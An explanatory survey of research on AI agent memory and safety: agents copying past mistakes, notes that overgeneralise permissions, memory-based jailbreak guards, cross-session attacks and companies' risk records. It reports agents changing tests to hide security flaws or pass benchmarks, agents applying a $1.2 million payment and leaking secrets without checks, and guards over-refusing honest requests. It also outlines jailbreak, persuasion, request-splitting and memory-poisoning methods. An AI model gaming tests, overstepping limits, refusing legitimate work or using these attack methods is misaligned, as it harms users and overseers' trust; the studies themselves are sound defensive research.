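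The researchers found that when a new task closely resembles a remembered one, the agent's output tends to resemble the remembered output. They call this the experience-following property. The correlation is weak evidence of imitation, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers. A better test was to replace the agent's own remembered outputs with correct ones while leaving the choice of examples unchanged. The driving agent immediately did better, so its mistakes came partly from copying earlier mistakes. When it also stored the new mistakes, they could spread to later tasks.

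What the agents stored therefore made a large difference. The researchers compared four policies, all starting from the same memory.

| What the agent added to memory | Health records: correct | Driving: successful | Network attacks: correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
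| Tasks that matched the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new, although only slightly for the network agent. The best policy used the correct answers to simulate a careful human reviewer, and few real agents have such a reviewer. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model, and none involved an attacker.

This policy is hard to apply to adversarial episodes because a correct refusal can look like an unfinished task, while handing over the address looks like a completed one. A filter that keeps only "successful" tasks would keep the record of complying, which was harmful in Han's experiment, and discard the record of refusing, which was helpful.

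Success at ordinary tasks may also make an agent less cautious. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested a coding agent before and after it had condensed its past work into strategies. When the agent ran on a large Qwen model, its refusal rate for harmful instructions fell by 45% once it had the strategies in its context, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. This is possibly because a memory full of finished tasks contains many examples of complying and few of refusing.

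But models don't always follow precedent. *History Anchors* (2026) gave models 100 scenarios in which the history showed three harmful actions in a row, and asked them to choose the next action. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never chose an unsafe one. When the prompt included one more sentence asking them to stay consistent with the earlier behaviour, the same four chose unsafe actions 91–98% of the time. Two other models chose unsafe actions even without that sentence.

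The effect of a bad precedent depends on the model and on the surrounding instructions about the past. A developer who tells an agent to "follow established practice" may make a harmless history harmful. The type of history probably matters too, because a series of openly harmful actions is recognizable as a bad example, whereas Han's record of complying looks like routine maintenance that went well.

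Han's result also has a more charitable explanation than imitation. An agent's memory of running a tool without trouble is some evidence that the request was legitimate, and a new employee who found such a note in the files might reason the same way. Adding "this later turned out to be an attack" to the record should reverse its effect if the agent treats the record as evidence, but might help much less if the agent merely copies what it did before. Han didn't test a corrected record, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

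### How notes lose their limits

Han wrote the memories in the experiment, but many agents write their own and have to decide how widely each lesson applies. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents often misjudge this even when nobody is trying to manipulate them.

In the main experiment, a user asks an agent to do a minor coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file. The agent asks for confirmation, and the user replies with something like "go ahead, no need to check with me". The agent finishes the chore and writes a note for future sessions. One note read "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". The user had given permission for one deletion, but the agent recorded it as a standing rule.

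The researchers then loaded the note into new sessions with high-stakes tasks. In one task, the user asks the agent to apply a month-end payment configuration, and the agent can see that this would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised the problem in all ten runs without the note, but applied the configuration without comment in all ten runs with it.

Across 300 simulated tasks, half in coding and half in everyday life, notes raised the rate of unsafe actions from below 1% to 66–81% for Sonnet 4.6 and 35–58% for Opus 4.7, depending on the type of task. The agents also skipped safety checks they could have run without bothering the user.

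Liang and colleagues separate two ways in which this can happen. Let $\text{sc}(H)$ be the situations in which the lesson of the original conversation *H* is justified, and $\text{sc}(m)$ the situations that the wording of the memory *m* covers. The agent overgeneralises when writing if the memory covers situations that the conversation doesn't justify:

$$\text{sc}(m)\setminus\text{sc}(H)\neq\emptyset$$

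The backslash means "but not in", and ∅ is the empty set. The agent can also overgeneralise when reading, by acting on the memory in a situation *x* that even its wording doesn't cover:

$$x\in\text{sc}_\pi(m),\quad x\notin\text{sc}(m),\quad x\notin\text{sc}(H)$$

Here $\text{sc}_\pi(m)$ is the set of situations in which the agent π actually acts on the memory. The note about confirmations is an error of writing. If the note had been "the user didn't need to confirm the deletion of this to-do file" and the agent had still skipped the payment check, that would have been an error of reading.

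Raw transcripts help tell the two apart because they contain the original conversation, so any harm they cause must come from how the agent reads them. The table shows how often the five Claude models acted without asking the user, averaged over 200 tasks.

| Model | No memory | Transcript | Own note |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33% | 80% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17% | 54% |
| Sonnet 5 | 8% | 11% | 39% |
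| Opus 4.8 | 1% | 16% | 16% |
| Fable 5 | 1% | 2% | 5% |

Both kinds of error occur, and for three of the five models the notes did much more damage than the transcripts. Fable 5, the strongest model in the test, was much less affected, so better models may partly solve this problem, though they haven't in every setting. In one experiment, agents made legitimate repairs to outdated software tests, then took a coding benchmark whose tests contradict the specification, so they could pass only by cheating. Notes from the repairs raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, while the older Sonnet 4.6 cheated only slightly more.

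The test repairs show how an accurate record of success can do harm. In a related experiment, the agent's notes came from ten repairs in which the program was right and the test was out of date. In the new task, the test was right and the program had a security flaw, such as giving an unknown user administrator rights. With its own notes, Sonnet 5 hid the flaw by changing the test in 82% of cases, compared with 3% without memory and 1% with transcripts. The notes left out why the earlier repairs had been correct.

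Careful wording of permission notes doesn't seem to be enough to prevent unsafe actions. A language model rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than what the user had said. Even the notes it rated as relatively narrow led to unsafe actions in 79% of cases, compared with 86% for the broadest. So someone who reviewed only the text of the notes could approve many that would still lead to harm.

### What a note written after an attack might do

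Permission notes made agents too trusting. After an attack, the greater worry is that a note will make the agent too suspicious. Another of Liang and colleagues' experiments comes closer to that case. Users told the agent about setbacks caused by someone letting errors through, such as failing an exam after lenient marking, and said they were tired of reassurance. The agent wrote notes about this, and in new sessions it had to comment on 40 sound arguments.

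With these notes, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in 60% of the sound arguments, up from about 1%. Sonnet 5 did so in 65%, Fable 5 in 54% and Opus 4.8 in 46%, each up from 4% or less. The effect on GPT-5.6 was slight. In one case, Opus 4.7 said that a passage in a business plan attacked a straw man, though it had praised the same passage when it had no memory.

An attack is also a setback in which the agent was too lenient, or nearly was. After the conversation about the sister's parcel, the support agent might write "verify all claims of authority carefully" or "be careful with address requests". If such notes work like the ones about rigour, the agent could start to see signs of fraud in ordinary requests, and an honest customer who has forgotten where she sent her sister's present would be among the first it wrongly suspected.

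This is a guess, and it might be wrong for several reasons. The users in the experiment asked for stricter feedback, whereas nobody asks the support agent to be more suspicious. Criticising an argument is also different from refusing a request. Liang and colleagues chose tasks outside the memory's proper scope and loaded the note into every session. An agent that retrieves notes by similarity would not see the warning when someone asks about opening hours, but it would see it for other address requests, most of which are honest.

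An attacker could also exploit the permission notes by doing several harmless chores with an agent, telling it each time not to bother asking, and waiting for it to write a general rule. Liang and colleagues point out that a filter for malicious content wouldn't catch such notes, because every conversation was harmless. They didn't test such an attack, but it would need little skill.

The researchers suggest that agents should record the task, the occasion and who gave permission, and that the system should ask the user before doing anything irreversible based on a remembered preference. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents use what they remember about their users, recommends a similar check on where a memory applies. It found that agents wrongly applied memories that were true of one person to other people or to shared decisions. The support agent could make the same mistake by applying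 a warning about account 4417 to other accounts.

A note about an attack could record who made the claim, what they asked for, what the agent did and which check settled the matter. Even a narrowly worded note can affect the agent's behaviour more broadly, so the shop would also have to test the agent with and without the note. The most informative test would use honest requests that resemble the attack.

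### What happens as records pile up

Han's agents had only one or two records in memory, and Liang and colleagues' permission notes came from single conversations. An agent in use for a year has thousands of records. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied how an agent's behaviour changes as records accumulate, but none of the records in their study came from attacks.

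Simply counting mistakes over time would be misleading. The researchers first ran an email assistant with memory on the mailbox of an employee at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Its unsafe responses increased over time, but so did those of an assistant without memory, partly because the emails became more sensitive as the company neared collapse.

To separate memory from the incoming work, they built the agent's memory from the first ℓ interactions, froze it, and gave the agent a fixed set of 40 test requests. The agent couldn't save anything from the tests. The researchers then rebuilt the memory with 200 more interactions and repeated the same requests. They also ran each request without memory, and blamed memory only if three conditions held: the response with memory was unsafe, the one without memory was safe, and the unsafe content matched something the agent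 had retrieved. For a memory design *a* and a set of test requests *T*, the rate is

$$q_a(\ell)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}U_a(x,\ell)$$

where $U_a(x,\ell)$ is 1 if memory caused an unsafe response to request *x* and 0 otherwise.

The rate generally rose as the memory grew. In simulations of a medical practice and a university registrar's office, it reached about 30–50% for designs that search widely through old records, but stayed flat, often at 10–20%, for a design that keeps only recent ones. Changing the order of the interactions did not remove the trend, so the amount of stored material seems to matter more than the order.

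Designs that summarise their records also tended to do worse. In one example, an assistant had seen that one employee would receive £15,000 in severance pay and another £25,000. It summarised these figures as a range for European staff, then told a third employee that she would get £20,000, which none of the original emails supported.

These rates are too high to use as estimates of everyday risk. The researchers picked requests that had caused trouble in a pilot run, though randomly chosen requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates. The language model that judged the responses was also too strict. In a check of 855 pairs of responses, it flagged memory as the cause in 161 cases, and a human annotator agreed with only 81 of them. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these errors can't explain the trend because they don't depend on the size of the memory. That is plausible, but they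 infer it from the types of error and don't report error rates at different memory sizes.

A second experiment avoids this problem by using secret strings in place of passwords, so that a text search can detect a leak. The agent writes a script for a user, such as one that checks whether a service is running, and saves a note on how to use it. In a later session, the user asks for the check again, and following the note exposes the secret string. The researchers left the note unchanged but surrounded it with up to 20,000 tokens (pieces of words) of unrelated, harmless developer conversations.

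Leaks became more common as the surrounding memory grew, in all seven combinations of model and agent software. Claude Haiku 4.5 got worse fastest and Claude Opus 4.6 slowest. GPT-5.4 levelled off at 10% in OpenClaw but reached 30% in another program, SecLaw. These rates are uncertain because there were only 20 test requests, so they represent about two and six requests. No agent pointed out that what it was doing was unsafe.

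Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that safety instructions lose some of their influence in a longer context, and that routine talk of configurations and services makes handling passwords seem normal. Either explanation would be a problem for an agent that relies on a remembered refusal. The support agent's note about the false fraud officer may work well the next morning, when memory holds little else. After another thousand parcels, the note may have less influence even if the agent still retrieves it.

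## Does remembering an attacker's tactics improve defence?

A record of one refusal may not help an agent against a manipulator who tells a different story. A record of the tactic is meant to apply more widely. For example, "People may claim inside authority and urgency to get past an identity check" fits both the woman who posed as a fraud officer and a man who says he is the courier and his van is blocking the road.

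In most of the designs below, a guard, not the acting agent, reads the record, so the agent never sees old refusals or mistakes that it might copy.

### The case for remembering

Attackers reuse techniques. *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that new jailbreaks largely recombine a limited stock of older ones, and that researchers can reconstruct unseen attacks from a few earlier techniques. A guard that remembers those techniques therefore has some chance of recognising a new attack built from them. Some automated attackers also keep a library of what has worked for them, which can put a defender that forgets everything at a disadvantage.

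Memory can also be updated quickly. Many guards are models that learn about attacks only in training, so adding a new attack means retraining, testing and redeploying them. A stored record takes effect the next time the guard retrieves it. *SafetyMem* (2026) refines a set of rules after each failure to detect an attack, without retraining, and strengthens its memory by generating harder variants of known attacks.

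It is hard to choose how general a record should be. A record of the exact words in a story about a sister's birthday present won't match the same tactic in a story about a courier, but a warning against urgency in general will match many people who really have lost a parcel.

### Storing attacks as numbers

A guard can store an attack as activations, the long lists of numbers a language model computes while processing a message, rather than as text. Messages with a similar purpose can produce similar activations even if their wording differs. The guard runs known attacks and harmless messages through a model and saves the activations from each. When a new message arrives, the guard finds the saved activations closest to those of the new message and checks whether they came mostly from attacks.

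A careful version adds a second stage, in which one model drafts a reply to the message in isolation and another judges whether the draft is harmful. If it is, the guard saves the new activations with the other attacks.

Stored activations are safer to keep than a transcript because no agent can obey a list of numbers. But people can't read them, so if the guard began refusing honest customers, the shop could find the record responsible without being able to tell what it meant. Activations also differ between models, so a shop that switched models would have to reprocess the old attacks, which it could do only if it had kept the hostile text.

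### Learning from memories that disagree

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, deal with attacks that nobody noticed. Their premise is that a planted memory may look plausible on its own but will lead the agent to reason differently from the way its honest memories do. The system works in five steps:

1. It retrieves several memories related to the request, four in most of the tests.
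2. The model reasons from each memory separately and reduces the result to a short chain of linked facts.
3. A language model writes down the consensus of these chains and checks each one against it.
4. The system drops any memory whose chain disagrees, and saves that chain in a second memory as a lesson.
5. Before the agent acts, the system compares its plan with the stored lessons. If the plan resembles one, the agent has to reconsider.

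Wei and colleagues first tested this defence against AgentPoison, on an agent that answers questions about health records. Without the defence, the attack reached its goal every time, with both models and both retrieval methods they tested. With it, poisoned records got through the retrieval stage at most about 2% of the time, but the attack still reached its goal in 6–36% of cases. On a general question-answering agent, the defence reduced the attack's final success rate from 28–54% to 18–43%. Against MINJA, which plants its records through ordinary queries, the rate fell from about two thirds to about a quarter.

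*A-MemGuard* reports a reduction in attack success of over 95% in the abstract for its ICML 2026 presentation. That figure matches the result at the retrieval stage on the health records. On the same records, attacks that reached their goal fell by between 64% and 94%, which is still a good result but leaves much more harm.

Comparing memories provided most of the benefit, and remembering lessons from past errors added much less. In one health-records setup, the attack succeeded 71% of the time with neither mechanism, 41% with the comparison alone, and 36% with both. Judging by the percentages, the test probably had about 47 questions, so the lessons may have stopped only two more attacks. The lessons had a larger effect on ordinary questions, where accuracy was 64% with them and 38% without, though it's unclear why.

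When the agent retrieved eight lessons at a time instead of four, fewer attacks succeeded, but its accuracy on ordinary questions dropped from 64% to 47%. Wei and colleagues attribute this kind of problem to distracting noise. With the defence, accuracy on ordinary questions ranged from 12 points lower to 14 points higher than without it. The defence also roughly doubled the agent's token use, from 3,600 to 7,800.

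The comparison needs several memories, most of them honest. Karamchandani and colleagues report that it works against MemoryGraft, which plants few records, but not against FARMA, which forges a majority of the records. A single memory, such as the shop's first note about a fake fraud officer, has nothing to be compared with. The adapted version that *MemForm* (2026) tests skips the check in that case and doesn't count the record as safe.

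A majority can also be wrong without any forgery. Suppose the support agent had handed over addresses to three impostors and refused a fourth. The three records of compliance would form the consensus, and the system would reject the refusal and store it as a lesson in what to avoid. Wei and colleagues assume that most of the agent's memory is benign, so their experiments don't cover this case.

### Storing the harmless request beside the attack

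MEMBRANE's memory is closer to the tactic record in the parcel example. Each entry, called a cell, describes one attack strategy, the action the attacker wants and the harm it would cause. The cell also lists conditions for blocking a request and for allowing a similar one. For agents with tools, it also records when the action is safe.

For the parcel attack, a cell might block anyone who claims inside authority and asks for data from an account they haven't verified. It might allow a customer who mentions a relative and a deadline but asks about an order on their own verified account. The cell would contain nothing about the woman who carried out the attack.

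Choi and colleagues sort cells by strategy rather than topic. They use eight named strategies, including persuasion, assumed personas, encoded text and requests split over several steps, plus a ninth category for anything else. One cell about false claims of authority could then cover requests about addresses, refunds and password resets.

The system learns from the guard's decisions on pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless but similar. If the guard allows the harmful request or refuses the harmless one, that error determines which side of its memory the system improves. One language model chooses whether to create, update or delete a cell, or do nothing, and another writes the content. Ordinary code then rejects badly formed cells and near-duplicates.

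When a request comes in, the guard's software retrieves the cells with the most similar embeddings. A language model called the retrieval critic discards those that don't apply, and the guard uses the rest to decide whether the request may reach the agent.

The researchers tested this on two public collections. AgentHarm contains harmful tasks for agents with tools, each with a harmless counterpart. HarmBench contains only harmful requests to a chatbot, so a large language model wrote the harmless counterparts. The guard learned from 80 HarmBench pairs and 32 AgentHarm pairs. The researchers then froze its memory and tested it on 320 new HarmBench pairs and 176 new AgentHarm pairs. All the language models in the main system were Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

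They scored each guard with F1, which combines the attack success rate *a* and the false refusal rate *r*:

$$F_1=\frac{2(1-a)(1-r)}{(1-a)+(1-r)}$$

A guard scores 0 if it refuses everything or allows everything, and scores high only if both error rates are low.

| Attack | How it disguises the request | HarmBench: attacks allowed / harmless refused / F1 | AgentHarm: attacks allowed / harmless refused / F1 |
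| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PAIR | Rewrites it repeatedly, guided by the target's replies | 16.0% / 4.1% / 89.5 | 44.3% / 7.4% / 69.5 |
| TAP | Searches a branching tree of rewrites | 8.2% / 4.9% / 93.4 | 26.3% / 8.9% / 81.5 |
| PAP | Uses persuasion, such as appeals to authority | 22.3% / 6.1% / 85.0 | 53.2% / 14.0% / 60.5 |
| ReNeLLM | Hides it in a task such as completing code | 0.3% / 4.1% / 97.8 | 11.9% / 9.7% / 89.2 |
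| FlipAttack | Reverses letters or words | 0.0% / 3.8% / 98.1 | 0.9% / 12.3% / 93.0 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Draws on a library of strategies that worked before | 20.5% / 2.9% / 87.4 | 42.8% / 8.0% / 70.5 |

MEMBRANE had the highest F1 of any guard in every case, though its lead against AutoDAN-Turbo on HarmBench was under one point. It did best against attacks whose text looks unusual, such as those with reversed letters. Its weakest results were against persuasion, which reads like normal conversation and is the closest of the six attacks to the story about the fraud team. More than half of the persuasion attacks on AgentHarm got through.

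The AgentHarm results also don't show how often an agent would have carried out a harmful action, because the researchers graded whether the model described the action, not whether it used tools to do so. And each attack was a single message, whereas the woman in the example changed her story over four messages.

The guard is also slow, taking about 13–15 seconds per request on the researchers' hardware. Removing the retrieval critic cut this to less than 2.5 seconds but lowered F1 by 1.7 points on HarmBench and 3.6 on AgentHarm.

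### Why attack memories make a guard refuse honest people

The main objection to remembering attacks is that it makes a guard mistake harmless requests for attacks. Choi and colleagues tested three guards with adaptive memories on AgentHarm. MEMBRANE refused 7–14% of the harmless requests, while the other two refused 28–53%.

Much of the problem comes from retrieval, because an honest request can bring up the record of an attack that resembles it. If the memory contains only attacks, everything it returns is a reason to refuse, and with each new record, more honest requests will resemble a stored attack. If the memory pairs conditions for refusing with conditions for allowing, the same search also returns a reason to allow the request.

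*A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes a system with the same design weakness. It adds or changes a rule only after it detects a harmful response to a request it didn't class as benign. Safe responses leave the memory unchanged, and a refusal usually counts as safe, so the update step can't detect when the system has refused a legitimate request.

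Choi and colleagues tested the explanation by adding the parts of their guard one at a time. The table gives averages over the six attacks and the undisguised original requests.

| What the guard could use | HarmBench: attacks allowed / harmless refused | AgentHarm: attacks allowed / harmless refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No memory | 52.8% / 4.3% | 36.2% / 14.3% |
| Past requests with the guard's verdicts | 42.4% / 1.9% | 30.3% / 12.7% |
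| Structured cells about attacks only | 15.5% / 13.7% | 18.7% / 27.3% |
| Cells with space for both sides, but no harmless examples to learn from | 13.7% / 12.2% | 20.8% / 29.3% |
| Cells written from pairs | 13.2% / 3.7% | 22.3% / 13.2% |
| The same cells with the retrieval critic | 11.2% / 3.9% | 21.7% / 14.0% |

The third row is probably the best evidence that tactics are worth storing. The guard stopped many more attacks with descriptions of attacks in memory than with raw past requests. But it also refused about three times as many harmless requests on HarmBench as it had with no memory, and nearly twice as many on AgentHarm. Giving each cell space for exceptions didn't reduce these false refusals by itself. They fell only when the guard had real examples of what to allow, which brought them back to roughly their level without memory.

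The harmless requests in HarmBench were fairly easy, since human raters thought they looked innocent. Choi and colleagues therefore also used two sets of harmless prompts that other researchers had written to resemble harmful ones. Adding the memory cut false refusals from 16% to 9% on XSTest and from 57% to 34% on OR-Bench-Hard, while the guard blocked as many plainly harmful XSTest prompts as before. The 34% rate is still high. Llama Guard 3, a trained classifier without such a memory, refused only 19%, although it blocked fewer of the harmful prompts.

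The low rate on AgentHarm also depends on the model. When the researchers repeated the test with four open models in place of Qwen3-8B, MEMBRANE refused 11–48% of the harmless requests. The largest, Qwen3-32B, refused 35–48%, so a bigger model doesn't necessarily refuse fewer of them. Pairing helps, but a developer can't assume that the 7–14% rate will hold with a different guard.

Whether MEMBRANE is the better guard also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. F1 gives equal weight to letting through a given share of attacks and refusing the same share of harmless requests. Against PAIR on AgentHarm, GuardAgent, another memory guard, let through 11% of attacks but refused 52% of harmless requests. Its F1 was 62, and MEMBRANE's was 69.5. A shop couldn't accept that many refusals, though a bank might in order to stop more attacks.

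The share of requests that come from attackers matters even more. Half the requests in these tests were harmful. Suppose instead that the shop gets 10,000 requests, ten of them from attackers. At the PAIR rates, MEMBRANE would stop five or six attackers and refuse about 740 honest customers, while GuardAgent would stop nine and refuse about 5,200. Most real customers would look less suspicious than AgentHarm's harmless tasks, but even at the 3–6% that MEMBRANE refused on HarmBench, the shop would turn away hundreds of customers to stop a few attackers. It would do better to have the guard trigger an extra identity check, so that a false alarm delays the customer by a minute instead of denying her the parcel.

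### Attacks the guard hasn't seen

A memory of past attacks would be of limited use if it only stopped repeats. Choi and colleagues tested whether it also helps against other attacks by filling the memory with examples of one attack and then using another. On HarmBench, the average F1 was 80.8 against a different attack and 92.8 against the same one. On AgentHarm, the figures were 69.5 and 79.0. The researchers describe this as keeping 87–88% of the same-attack performance.

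That description is too favourable for AgentHarm, where a guard with no memory scored 71.5. The comparison is rough, because the no-memory average includes undisguised requests, which may be easier to catch. Still, there is little sign that remembering one attack on an agent helped against a different one. On HarmBench, the guard scored only 60.5 without memory, so what it learned there clearly transferred. Persuasion was again a weak spot, and on AgentHarm no other attack prepared the guard well for it.

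The variety of examples may matter more than the number. Seven warm-up pairs raised F1 on HarmBench by about 20 points, and 80 pairs raised it by 32.6. Later examples of a familiar strategy mostly refined existing cells. A shop might therefore need only a short list of tactics, as long as the list covers the strategies its attackers use.

In the most realistic experiment, the guard kept learning during the test. The researchers gave it examples of five attacks, then sent it a mix of harmless requests and requests that used the sixth. The guard had to decide on each request before it could learn from it, and no request appeared twice.

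By the end of the stream, F1 had improved in 11 of the 12 combinations of attack and benchmark, compared with the same memory without further learning. It improved most for persuasion attacks. On AgentHarm, the share of attacks that got through fell from 74% to 35% for persuasion and from 31% to 2% for ReNeLLM.

False refusals also rose in 11 of the 12 streams, even though every attack came with a harmless counterpart. In the persuasion stream on AgentHarm, they rose from 5% to 17%. F1 accounts for false refusals, so the guard was still better overall.

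Retraining makes a guard even stricter. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, adjusting the model itself, on the same kind of examples and tested it on the unseen attack from HarmBench. It let through only about 1% of attacks, compared with 13% for the guard that kept learning through memory. But it refused 18–20% of harmless requests, compared with 4–5% for the memory-based guard. On OR-Bench-Hard, it refused 94%. Fine-tuning apparently made the model stricter about all requests, whereas a new memory cell affects only the requests that retrieve it.

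### Who tells the guard which requests were attacks?

One objection to these results is that the guard learned its first cells from requests the researchers had already labelled as harmful or harmless, but a shop has no such labels for its customers.

In the streams, a reviewer model from a different family judged each interaction without seeing the benchmark's labels. When the researchers replaced its judgements with the correct labels, the final F1 on HarmBench changed by at most 1.6 points for any attack. A good reviewer can apparently substitute for labels, at least for attacks like these.

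But the system was still given a harmless counterpart for every attack, and the ablation shows that its performance depends heavily on them. When the woman with the sister's parcel contacts the shop, no honest customer sends a matching request. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a language model could write the counterpart at the time. They had already used one to write the HarmBench counterparts. Three of the researchers checked 100 of these and found none that a majority thought would be harmful to answer. But the model had started from requests already known to be harmful. The experiment doesn't show that the method works on live traffic, where the reviewer may be wrong about whether the original request is an attack.

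A shop could perhaps find real examples of requests to allow in its own records. If the guard challenges a customer who then passes the identity check, her request is a good example. Collecting these would be slower than generating examples, but they would come from the people the guard is most likely to refuse by mistake.

No source of counterparts helps with an attack that also fools the reviewer. If the guard and the reviewer both accept the story about the fraud team, the system learns nothing about the tactic and may treat the conversation as an example of a harmless request. A reviewer from a different model family is less likely to make the same mistake as the guard, but a convincing lie about something outside the conversation could fool any model that can't check it.

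### Attacks on the guard's own memory

Attackers can also poison what a guard learns from experience. Choi and colleagues first tested an attacker who could feed false verdicts to the learning process but couldn't see inside it. With false examples introduced at a rate of 20%, the share of successful jailbreaks rose only from 2.1% to 2.5%. When the attacker tried to make the guard distrust harmless requests, false refusals rose from 10.8% to 15.4%.

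They then gave the attacker direct write access to the store. Jailbreaks still succeeded at most 2.5% of the time, because the guard treats retrieved cells as background information, not as orders. But false refusals reached 32.1%. Someone who wanted to hurt the shop could fill the guard's memory with fake attacks that look like ordinary delivery questions, and the guard would then turn away honest customers who ask such questions.

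Provenance fixed this in the experiment. The system ranks each cell by its similarity to the request, multiplied by a weight *w* that depends on where the cell came from:

$$\text{rank}(x,m)=w_m\times\frac{1+\cos(x,m)}{2}$$

Vetted cells have a weight of 1, and the researchers gave unvetted ones 0.1. A planted cell that matches the request perfectly therefore scores only 0.1, while a vetted cell with no similarity to the request (a cosine of 0) scores 0.5. The planted cells never reached the guard, and false refusals returned to about 10–11%. A genuine lesson with the same low weight would not reach the guard either, so the shop would have to vet new tactics quickly for its guard to benefit from them.

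Choi and colleagues didn't test an attacker who can write to the store and knows the guard's instructions. Such an attacker could target the conditions for allowing requests, for example by adding a false exception for members of the fraud team.

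## Should an agent remember who attacked it?

A record of a tactic doesn't need a name, so the shop could delete everything it knows about the woman with the sister's parcel and still keep the lesson. The note about account 4417 also leads the agent to distrust one customer, whatever she asks for next. An error in a tactic record inconveniences many honest people a little, while the harm from an error in a record about a person falls entirely on one customer, who may never learn why the agent keeps refusing her.

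### Attacks spread over several sessions

The best reason to remember people is that some attacks are visible only across several sessions. Suppose a customer asks on Monday which courier has a parcel, on Wednesday when it will arrive, and on Friday what proof of identity the courier wants. Each question is ordinary, but together the answers might help someone intercept the parcel. A record of tactics wouldn't reveal this, because no single message contains a trick.

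Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much attackers gain by splitting up a request. They broke two harmful goals, a phishing kit and an incendiary device, into harmless-looking steps. They gave the steps to nine models in one message, over several turns of one conversation, or in a separate session for each step. An attempt succeeded if the combined results met at least half the items on a checklist. On average, 18.7% of attempts succeeded with one message, 26% with one conversation and 37.4% with separate sessions. Splitting made no meaningful difference for some models, including GPT-5.4.

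Their detector keeps a list of what each account has obtained. Experts first write down the components that various attacks require. For each session *j*, a language model reads the assistant's outputs and produces a row of zeros and ones, $v_j$, showing which components the session supplied. The account's record combines the rows:

$$V=v_1\lor v_2\lor\dots\lor v_n$$

The symbol ∨ means "or", so a component stays on the list once any session has supplied it. The detector flags an account that holds a large enough share of any one attack's components.

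In 336 test cases, a judge that looked at each session separately caught 44.6% of attacks, while Magnet caught 75.0%. Magnet's flags were almost as accurate as the judge's, with about 95% correct compared with 96.2%. A simpler detector that picked out the 20 most suspicious messages from an account's whole history caught 72.0%, so most of the benefit came simply from looking across sessions.

Reading more history doesn't always help detect attacks. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, simulated 26 attacks and had a language model soften their wording until 12 of them contained no session that looked wrong by itself. Detection rates fell by about half, both for a judge that read one session at a time and for a model that read the entire history at once. Detection fell less with a memory limited to the 50 most telling fragments. The test was small and used only Claude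 models as judges.

Repeated attempts are also evidence of intent. Suppose one customer in 1,000 is an attacker, and the guard raises an alarm in 80% of attackers' sessions and 5% of honest customers' sessions. If a customer has had *n* sessions and every one set off an alarm, the odds that she is an attacker are

$$\frac{1}{999}\times\left(\frac{0.80}{0.05}\right)^n$$

The chance that the user is an attacker is only 1.6% after one alarm, but about 80% after three. If an agent forgets each session, its estimate never rises above 1.6%, because it treats every alarm as the first.

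### What AI companies keep about their users

OpenAI and Anthropic both carry signs of risk from one conversation to another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that users can combine permissible steps "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools" into something harmful. When an account reaches a risk threshold for cybersecurity or biology, OpenAI may review it, watch it more closely, restrict what it can do, or ban it. The company has also trained the model to follow a stricter refusal policy for accounts it considers higher risk. Two people can therefore ask the same question about computer security and get different answers because of what their accounts did earlier.

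ChatGPT uses "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier conversations, to handle suicide, self-harm and violence towards others. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), the company keeps these notes for a limited but unspecified time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In tests spanning several conversations, safe responses improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. The notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contained mistakes.

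According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company removes a chat from its storage systems within 30 days after the user deletes it. But if its safety systems flag a chat as a violation, Anthropic may keep the chat for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. A score can therefore outlast the chat by five years, and by then neither the user nor a reviewer can check whether the score was fair.

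Since June 2026, Anthropic has also kept all prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, including those of business customers for whom it previously stored nothing. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as jailbreaks that try hundreds of slight variations of one prompt.

### Why cheap identities make every newcomer suspect

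A record about account 4417 is useless if the woman opens a new account tomorrow. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), so accounts are probably easy to create.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (1999; journal version 2001), Friedman and Resnick used game theory to work out what happens when people can freely change names to shed a bad reputation. In each round of their game, players meet random partners and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets any points. Players can see the history attached to a partner's current name. After each round, a fraction α of the players leave and new ones replace them.

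If names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who misbehaved in the previous round, and almost everyone cooperates. If names are free, a player can cheat, collect 2 points instead of 1, and return under a new name. To deter this, the other players have to make it costly to be new. In a system that Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues", established players cheat newcomers some of the time and the newcomers put up with it. When the population is large and mistakes are rare, the average payoff per round is close to

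$$1-\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}$$

compared with 1 under full cooperation. If a tenth of the players are new each round, about 5% of the benefit disappears. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other equilibrium does significantly better in a large population where people sometimes make mistakes. Honest newcomers pay because nobody can tell them apart from cheats who have come back.

The shop would face the same problem. If it distrusted flagged accounts but trusted new ones, attackers would open new accounts, so it would have to demand more proof from every new customer. Its position may even be worse than in the game, because players there want to stay and build a reputation, while the woman with the parcel story needs to succeed only once.

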